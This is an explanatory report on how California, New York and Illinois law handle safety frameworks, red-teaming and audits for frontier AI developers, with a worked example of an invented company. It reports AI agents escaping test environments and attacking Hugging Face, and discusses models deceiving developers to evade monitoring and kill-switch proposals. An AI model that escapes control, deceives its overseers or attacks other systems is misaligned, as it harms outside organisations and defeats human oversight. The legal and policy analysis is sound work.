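# Safety certification and red-teaming requirements for frontier AI developers

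## What certification and red-teaming mean in frontier AI law

Safety certification of frontier AI is a formal statement that a highly capable AI model, or the company that built it, meets a safety requirement. The developer, an outside assessor or a government can make the statement. Part of the evidence comes from red-teaming, in which people attack a model to test its safeguards. In 2023 OpenAI openly argued that governments should license the most powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Licensing then lost support in the United States and Europe. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since enacted milder rules, and people now use the word "certification" for arrangements that have little in common.

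### Frontier models and safety frameworks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. This definition is hard to enforce, so most laws replace it with a compute threshold, a minimum number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's SB 53 applies once a developer trains a model with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Later fine-tuning counts toward the total (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the legislation archive AGORA). The EU's AI Act applies its safety duties from 10^25 operations, a tenth as many (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*).

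Compute is only a proxy for danger. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) prefer to call a system "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, because a model's abilities bear more directly on risk than the resources used to train it. Their argument has merit, since better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. But a developer can estimate compute before training starts, and so learn early whether the law will apply, while benchmark results are available only once the model exists. SB 53 requires state officials to consider this kind of early certainty, among other factors, when they recommend new definitions.

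Many laws also set a revenue threshold. Under SB 53, a frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large developer's main duty is usually to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which California's SB 53 calls a frontier AI framework. In it, the developer explains how it assesses, limits and manages catastrophic risk, including which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it tests for them, what safeguards it then adds, how it protects the model from theft, and how it decides on release. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take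 one of a few listed forms, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) reports that twelve companies had published one by May 2025. California has since required large developers to keep the commitments in their frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

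### A red-team exercise from goal to score

The term "red-teaming" comes from Cold War military simulations in which a red team played the enemy. Computer security specialists borrowed it, and AI developers took it from them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured effort "to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". To red-team a chatbot, testers mostly type prompts, looking for wording that gets the model to do what its developer tried to prevent.

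NIST ran a harmless version in a pilot program called ARIA. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organizations submitted seven applications. In one scenario, the chatbot had to be an expert on a television series without revealing anything that happens after a chosen episode. The scripted questions concerned *Friends*, with the cutoff at season 4, episode 22. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that the spoilers stood in for privileged or dangerous information, such as details about hazardous biological materials, which testers could not safely handle in an open exercise.

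A chatbot failed if it revealed a later plot twist, however indirectly the tester asked, or if it withheld something harmless, such as what else the main actors had appeared in. Without the second rule, a chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score. Red-teamers tried to provoke either failure, then recorded how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort it took. Trained assessors also read the conversations and made their own judgments.

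NIST (2025) published example scores on a scale where 10 is the most risk. One spoiler chatbot scored 3.55 under red-teaming, the average of 3.75 from the assessors' labels and 3.34 from the red-teamers' own impressions. It scored lower, 2.29, on the short scripted test. Surprisingly, its worst score, 4.29, came from ordinary users who were not attacking it, mostly because of how they rated the experience themselves.

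A score of 3.55 is neither a pass nor a fail because NIST set no pass mark, and NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that the program is not designed for certification. To turn such a score into a certificate, somebody has to choose the testers, decide how much time they get, set the worst acceptable score, and attach a consequence to missing it. A law that only requires "red-teaming" specifies none of these things. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, published in 2023 by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, likewise argued that without a shared definition, a testing requirement is wide open to interpretation, and that a model that has gone through red-teaming is not necessarily safe.

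### Four things that people call certification

In self-certification, the developer vouches for itself. An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, provided for yearly certification reports from developers. A new state office would have reviewed them and published summaries, according to the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024). SB 53 has no such certificate, but it prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. An ordinary sentence on a company's website can therefore carry legal risk. A developer that vouches for itself has a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early so that a product can launch on time.

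In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether the developer did what its own safety framework says. Homewood and colleagues describe one method, in which the reviewer turns the framework into a list of specific controls, then looks for evidence of each in documents, staff interviews and technical systems. Illinois will require a compliance audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Anthropic had earlier volunteered for roughly yearly outside reviews, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

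An adequacy assessment judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, regardless of what the developer promised. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the very largest developers to be assessed this way by independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private assessors licensed by the government. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each.

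Government approval before release is the strictest arrangement, because the developer may not offer the model until an authority agrees. China's rules for public AI services come closest to it. A power to stop a model is different because the developer does not have to make its case before release. Under the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, a developer may release a model unless the Secretary of Commerce finds an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary must justify the order if the developer contests it. In practice, the distinction can be unclear. In June 2026 the US administration restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold one back. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls this a de facto licensing scheme.

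The gap between compliance and adequacy is the one most likely to mislead a reader of certificates. Suppose an invented company, Larkfield AI, promises in its framework to run 100 adversarial conversations before each release, and to hold the model back if it gives dangerous help in more than 10 of them. Larkfield runs the test and the model gives dangerous help in 7. The safety officer signs the form, and the company publishes the result and releases the model. A compliance auditor checks the logs, the count, the signature and the date, finds everything in order, and passes Larkfield.

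An adequacy assessor calculates that if each attempt independently has a 7% chance of success, a user who tries ten times has about a 52% chance (1 − 0.93^10) of succeeding at least once. The assessor also notices that Larkfield does nothing to limit repeated attempts, and that the testers used only the plain chatbot, while customers can connect the model to a web browser and other tools. Larkfield fails the adequacy assessment on the same facts, even though it kept all its promises. A company with excellent safeguards that skipped a promised review would fail the compliance audit but might well pass the adequacy assessment. Compliance audits also give a cautious legal department a reason to promise less, since a modest framework is easier to follow.

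### From statute to decision

A statute rarely contains enough detail to settle a case like Larkfield's. Getting from the statute to a decision about a particular model usually takes several steps, which different people control. The legislature passes a statute with a general duty, and a public body adds detail through binding implementing rules. Technical standards then specify the tests and measurements, an assessor applies them to a developer, and someone with legal authority decides what happens next.

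The FRONTIER Act spells out most of this chain. The statute would set a general test that weighs benefits against risk. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue rules on what frameworks must contain and who may become an IVO. The bill leaves the choice of benchmarks to applicants for IVO licenses. Each applicant would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary could grant a license only after finding every element of the plan adequate. The IVO would then assess the developer. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model. Officials and assessors would therefore decide much of what "adequate" means after Congress has voted.

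The bill would have the Under Secretary write these rules through "notice-and-comment rulemaking" (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026), the usual way US federal agencies make binding rules. The agency publishes a draft, and anyone may send written comments. The agency must consider the comments and respond to the significant ones, then publish the final rule and explain its basis and purpose. A rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later, and opponents can ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary or as going beyond the statute. The comment process also gives well-staffed companies a second chance to shape a requirement they could not keep out of the statute. Rulemaking often takes a year or more, so 180 days looks optimistic.

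The EU AI Act states frontier developers' duties in broad terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. In California, developers work out most of the detail themselves. A California State Assembly committee wrote that an earlier version of SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' safety plans.

### Five questions to put to a frontier AI law

Two laws can both require "independent testing" and still have very different effects. The differences show up in the answers to five questions.

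1. Whom does the law cover? A compute threshold alone can catch a small laboratory with one large model, and a revenue test can let the same laboratory go.
2. What must developers test? The duty may concern the model alone, or also its safeguards, its protection against theft, and versions that the company uses only in-house and never releases.
3. Who judges the result? It may be the developer, an auditor whom the developer picks and pays, a licensed assessor or a public official.
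4. Against what standard? The judge may apply the developer's own framework, a published technical standard, or an open term such as "adequate".
5. What follows a failure? Sometimes only publication does. A law can also provide for a fine, an order to fix the problem, or a halt to the model.

Most frontier AI laws in force require developers to disclose their tests, but few require a model to pass one. SB 53 requires a large developer, before or when it releases a new frontier model, to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A bad result blocks the release only if the developer's own framework requires it. CSIS finds that US state bills have drifted toward "narrower disclosure requirements rather than substantive obligations" as they moved through legislatures. During that process, New York's legislators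 dropped a ban on deploying high-risk models from their bill. ARI argues that no law or proposal anywhere requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. That is a fair description of the US state laws, but it is too strong for Europe, where the AI Act obliges the developers of the largest models to reduce serious risks as well as assess them.

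## California: published safety frameworks after a vetoed audit bill

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, even if the developer's own safety framework allowed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, makes large developers publish a framework and follow it, but lets them choose most of the commitments in it. In 2026, after AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organizations' systems, Newsom moved to bring back parts of the bill he had vetoed.

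### SB 1047: a yearly audit and a ban on unreasonable risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The developer would have estimated the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. A fine-tuned version also counted as a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill had no revenue test, so even a small laboratory that trained a covered model would have had the full set of duties.

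Those duties began before training. The developer had to protect the model against theft, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to include a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also had to explain how the tests accounted for later changes to the model, including the removal of safeguards and the addition of tools. Larkfield AI, the invented company that tested only the plain chatbot, would have had trouble meeting this last requirement.

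The bill would have required a developer to assess whether a model could cause critical harm before releasing it, and to record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained, though the bill set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable". To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, and how it compared with developers of similarly powerful models.

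From 2026, the bill would have required an outside auditor to check each developer's compliance with the statute every year, including its duty to take reasonable care over safeguards. An auditor could hardly have confirmed that a developer had met this duty without judging whether its safeguards were good enough, so the audit would have been partly an assessment of adequacy.

The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have signed a yearly statement of compliance for the state Attorney General. The statement would have included an assessment of the risk that the company's protocol might fail to prevent critical harm even if everyone complied with it.

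The state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year, written binding rules for the audits, and issued guidance on preventing unreasonable risk. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve all of these before they took effect. One seat would have been reserved for the AI industry, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. That restriction might have made the industry seat hard to fill.

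The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a violation. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the court could also impose a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the first fine could have reached $10 million.

### The veto and the replies to it

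In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill determined which models to regulate. He wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also argued that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He worried about innovation and wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. He remained open to state regulation and agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe.

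The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had all backed the bill, called the veto "a setback for responsible AI development around the world" in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The blogger thezvi attacked the reasoning for the veto in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He argued that if the state lets companies build unsafe systems and then restricts what people may do with them, it cannot enforce those restrictions on the users, let alone on the systems.

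The bill's supporters had the stronger argument. The danger of small models is a reason to cover them too, but it does little to justify exempting large ones. Newsom's point about the setting in which a model is used makes sense for a hiring tool or a medical device, but the harms in SB 1047 depended mostly on what a model could do. For example, a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can do so through an ordinary chat window.

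### SB 53: developers choose their own tests

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In the intervening year, a group of experts he had convened published a report on frontier AI policy. In *Trust but Verify*, a multi-author report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) traces SB 53's approach to that group. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims.

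The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) kept the 10^26 threshold and dropped the $100 million cost test, so Newsom's complaint about using compute as a measure also applies to the law he signed. The main change in coverage is the second tier, for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A frontier developer below that line must publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But the act's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones face no fine under it for ignoring these duties.

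SB 53 lists ten topics for a large developer's framework, but requires the developer to describe only how it "approaches" each one. One topic is the risk of using a model inside the company. The developer must also explain how it reviews its safeguards before extensive in-house use as well as before a release. The act does not specify which tests to run, how many attacks to try or what result is too dangerous, and it does not use the word "red-teaming".

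The provisions on outside evaluators leave developers just as much discretion. The framework need only describe the developer's approach to using them. Where the transparency report must state how far evaluators took part, a developer can, on a plain reading, lawfully report that they took no part. The duty may still encourage developers to use them, since few companies would want to report no outside testing when a competitor lists its outside testers.

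A company must keep the promises in its published framework. If Larkfield were a large developer and released a model that gave dangerous help in 12 of 100 test conversations, when its framework allowed 10, it would break the law and could owe up to $1 million. It could also rewrite the framework to allow 20. SB 53 would then require it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official would need to approve the justification. The act sets no minimum standard for frameworks.

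Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts if a catastrophic risk has come about. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have set a lower threshold for reporting and a 72-hour deadline. It would have covered a model that acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

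### Few powers for state agencies

In July 2025, the draft of SB 53 still let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by rule. The final act leaves that decision to the legislature. Starting in January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

The Office of Emergency Services has slightly more power. It runs the reporting system, reviews developers' incident reports, and receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It may also issue regulations that let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard. The act gives neither agency the power to prescribe a test, set a risk threshold, license evaluators, reject a weak framework or block a model's release. New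 York, which modeled its law on SB 53, gave its regulator broader power to write rules.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, and the maximum per violation is about 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company in the upper tier. Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must keep the full text for five years, but SB 53 omits the right SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General to see it on request. Checking whether developers comply therefore depends heavily on the Attorney General's general powers of investigation and on employees, whom the act protects if they report a danger or a violation.

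### Disputes and lawsuits in 2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, after the legislature found that developers' voluntary reporting was not always consistent or detailed enough. *Trust but Verify* treats the proper level of detail as one of the choices California still has to make.

An early dispute concerned the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that the framework called for safeguards against deceptive or uncooperative behavior by such a model, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, because it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, which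 it believed this one lacked. Companies write their own frameworks and can leave them ambiguous, and under SB 53 no agency can issue an official interpretation. A court could settle the question only if the Attorney General sued.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a different matter. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations, Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

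The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while experimenting with its models, told the public that it kept these experiments under strict control, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has said that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

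The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because a plaintiff can base an unfair competition claim on the breach of another statute. But the state has a clear reason to use the older laws, since they allow a court to order a company to change its conduct, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. The attack also fits poorly with SB 53's definition of an incident. A break-in that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the act describes.

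Private groups have also used the unfair competition law. On November 12, four advocacy organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

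### The September 2026 order and the November recommendations

Newsom had already begun to change course. In September 2026 he signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. He then issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) on September 18. It gave the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria and application process for IVOs, and until December 1, 2027 to complete groundwork for the auditor law.

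The order also told the agency to report by November 16 on whether four changes to the law would be feasible and effective:

- Large frontier developers would have IVOs on site in their laboratories for periodic audits and evaluations.
- An IVO would verify their frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.
- Frontier models would need a "kill switch", which an IVO would keep testing.
- Developers would have to report a wider range of loss-of-control incidents.

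The kill switch closely resembles the shutdown duty in SB 1047, and the audits resemble that bill's yearly check. Under the second proposal, verification would follow standards that an IVO had found adequate. The choice of standards would therefore move from the developer to a private assessor rather than to the state.

The recommendations, published on November 18, went further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state itself should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It should also be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap was not among the topics in the September order. The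 summary does not give a pass mark for the tests or define an emergency, and the strength of the new powers would depend on both.

None of this binds developers yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027 (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). At the start of December, Newsom announced plans for another order to help agencies put new AI rules into effect faster once they become law (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026). Agencies can draft procedures and look for staff before a statute passes, but a general duty to pass independent tests would have to come from the legislature.

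## New York: a regulator with power to write rules

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final version closely follows SB 53, but it also creates an office to administer the law, with power to write binding rules. Legislators added that power in the same amendment that removed the law's ban on releasing dangerous models. The office therefore has broad authority over what developers disclose but no safety standard of its own to enforce.

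### How the audit and the release ban disappeared

The bill introduced in March 2025 would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The auditor would have checked compliance with all of a developer's main duties, and the lead auditor would have signed the report to certify the results. Those duties included putting "appropriate safeguards" in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths from a biological weapon, and not deploying a model that created such a risk. Part of the audit would therefore have been to assess whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, as under California's SB 1047.

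Legislators dropped the audit before they passed the bill in June 2025. The version they passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), also lacks the earlier bill's whistleblower protections and its requirement that safety protocols be specific enough for an outsider to check. It kept the ban on deployment and the duty to record tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Each developer would have judged the risk of its own model, and the state Attorney General could have challenged that judgment in court.

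Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature pass a follow-up law, called a chapter amendment in New York, with changes she had already negotiated, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had a point, since the bill did not define an "appropriate" safeguard or an "unreasonable" risk. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) expected the amendment to remove the ban but could not tell whether the duty to have safeguards would survive.

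The amendment removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. As printed by the New York State Senate (2026), it repealed the whole 2025 text and replaced it. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original text was due to take effect 90 days after the December signing, and Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1424* (2026) gives the effective date as March 19. The ban was therefore apparently in force, on paper, for eight days.

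| | Introduced March 2025 | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on deploying a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test records that outsiders could repeat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who carries the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | Same | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
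| Highest fine for a first violation | 5% of training compute cost | $10 million | $1 million |
| State agency with power to write rules | No | No | Yes |

For a company that had spent $1 billion on training compute, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million and then to $1 million. The revenue test also exempts labs that spend heavily on training but sell little. The amendment removed a clause in the 2025 text that covered smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs at a compute cost of more than $5 million. That clause had partly addressed Newsom's complaint that laws of this kind ignore small models.

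### What developers must do from January 2027

The final law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. As in California, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and must issue a transparency report with each new model. It must also review the framework every year.

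New York's and California's framework requirements cover the same ten topics in slightly different wording. California's law requires a framework to cover how a developer "approaches" each topic, while New York's requires one that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the requirements identical, but the difference could matter because New York's Attorney General can seek a fine from a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, and a framework with one vague sentence on testing would be harder to defend there.

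Developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. California allows 15 days. Both states set a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger.

The faster deadline applies to fewer events than the 2025 text covered. That text included a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final law borrows California's narrow definition. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 probably met the older test, but the final law would probably exclude it unless the agents had deceived OpenAI.

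Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that most of those agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not released. Like California, New York covers such models by requiring large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

New York also requires large developers to register. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the final act, bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's name, offices, contacts and major owners, which for a privately held company means anyone who owns 5% or more. Developers must renew it at least every two years, and the state publishes a list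 of those that have filed.

The filing requirement is weaker than a license because the act does not let officials reject a complete statement on the grounds that a model is unsafe. A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to have to register.

The Attorney General can seek larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. As in California, the penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers. The 2025 text also let the Attorney General seek a court order to stop a violation. The final act provides only for fines, although it leaves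 remedies under other laws intact.

### The new office and its rulemaking power

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that its first full-time employee, announced in September, was Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company. He is the deputy director and will oversee the rollout of the act.

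DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1 to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the act and other AI safety laws, and said she was still hiring for it. DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rules by early December 2026, so developers will probably have only the statute to guide them at first.

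Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) sets out the rulemaking power in two sentences. The first authorizes DIGIT to "adopt rules and regulations to implement the provisions of this article as needed". Under the second, DIGIT "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" where this would help safety and transparency. Its examples include information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office. "Consider" is an unusual word for granting a legal power, so a developer might argue that DIGIT may only think about new requirements, though a court would probably read the sentence as letting DIGIT adopt them.

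The registration section also gives DIGIT some power, because it says that a disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office". DIGIT could try to use the registration form to ask about testing, although the details the act lists for the form are mostly about ownership and contacts.

Together, these powers could let DIGIT require detailed disclosures about red-teaming. Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company from the first section, were a large developer in New York. DIGIT could probably make it publish how many adversarial conversations its testers ran, how many succeeded, and whether the testers could connect the model to a web browser. It could also ask for the chance that a user who tries ten times will succeed at least once. Larkfield would then have to publish the 52% figure alongside the more reassuring 7%.

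DIGIT probably could not make Larkfield run the missing test with a browser, lower its limit of 10 dangerous answers or delay the release. Those would be new safety duties, and the act only lets DIGIT implement existing ones and add reports or publications. A yearly audit or a pass mark would very likely need new legislation for the same reason, and DIGIT cannot raise the fines or change the revenue threshold. The bill's history would also count against a bold rule, because legislators considered an audit and a release ban and then removed both. New York's courts have been strict with agencies that exceed their authority. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down smoking restrictions that a public health council had written after the legislature repeatedly failed to agree on any.

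It is less clear whether DIGIT could require outside testing. A framework must describe in detail how the developer handles "using third parties" to assess risks and safeguards. DIGIT might adopt a rule that a developer with no outside testers has not complied because it has nothing to describe. The developer would reply that the act requires it only to describe its practice, whatever that is. That reading fits the text better, because the transparency report, like California's, allows a developer to report no outside involvement.

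According to Spangler, Hochul has said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch". On the same reading of the act, DIGIT could ask developers whether they can shut a model down, but could not order them to build a kill switch.

### Whether disclosure can become supervision

The law firm Alston & Bird writes that DFS now has direct authority over large AI developers and must set standards for both model safety and transparency. That goes further than the final text, which does not require DIGIT to set a safety standard.

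Disclosure rules can still change what companies do. If DIGIT required every framework to state a numerical limit for dangerous answers and the test behind it, each developer would choose its own limit, but the Attorney General could then fine the developer for exceeding it. Officials could also compare the limits and ask the company with the weakest one to explain itself in public. DIGIT might also make developers list the technical standards they follow and give reasons for ignoring others. California's agencies have no power to impose such requirements, which could make vague promises specific enough to enforce.

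DFS has experience with rules of this sort. Its cybersecurity regulation, in force since 2017, requires many banks and insurers to undergo regular penetration tests and file a yearly statement about their compliance. DFS licenses those companies and can send examiners to inspect them, but the RAISE Act gives DIGIT no comparable right to enter a laboratory, question its staff or test a model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* said the planned office would "evaluate" large developers, but under the final act the office mostly has to rely on what developers send it.

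A financial regulator may also lack the expertise to judge safety tests. Checking whether a framework covers ten topics is ordinary compliance work, and Gilman's background suits it. But judging whether testers tried hard enough to get a model to help with a pathogen takes people who have run such tests, and DIGIT would have to hire or borrow them. DFS has some experience with AI as a security threat. It has told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful model may be a reason to update their risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. That experience is useful, but it concerns the companies a model might harm rather than the company that built it.

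The act lets the office pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies, which could then help it. Narayan argues that states could share such reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. If so, a financial regulator would have at least one advantage over a new technical agency.

Others object to giving officials this much power. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argued that the bill strengthened the executive at the expense of legislative oversight. It addressed an earlier version, which gave the power mainly to the Attorney General. The final act gives the Attorney General fewer open-ended standards to apply but leaves more of the detail to an agency. The White House objects to strict state laws altogether and told Spangler that a "patchwork" of them would undermine American innovation. Several federal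 bills would override at least part of the act.

DIGIT has no mandate to judge safety, which is a more immediate limit than its lack of expertise, and only legislators can give it that mandate. From January 2028, the office must send them a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends to the act.

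## Illinois: yearly independent audits

From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it has complied with the state's AI safety law, SB 315. California and New York had dropped this requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state mandate for independent audits of frontier developers. The audit checks whether a developer kept its promises, even if they were modest, and no state agency has the power to tell auditors how to conduct it. A rival bill, SB 3444, required no audit and would have protected developers from many lawsuits if they published their safety plans.

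### What the auditor checks

Legislators in several states had tried to require outside checks before. CSIS reports that California legislators added a requirement to hire outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it before the final text. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025) would have required a yearly audit of whether a developer followed its own safety protocol, but the bill stalled in April 2025.

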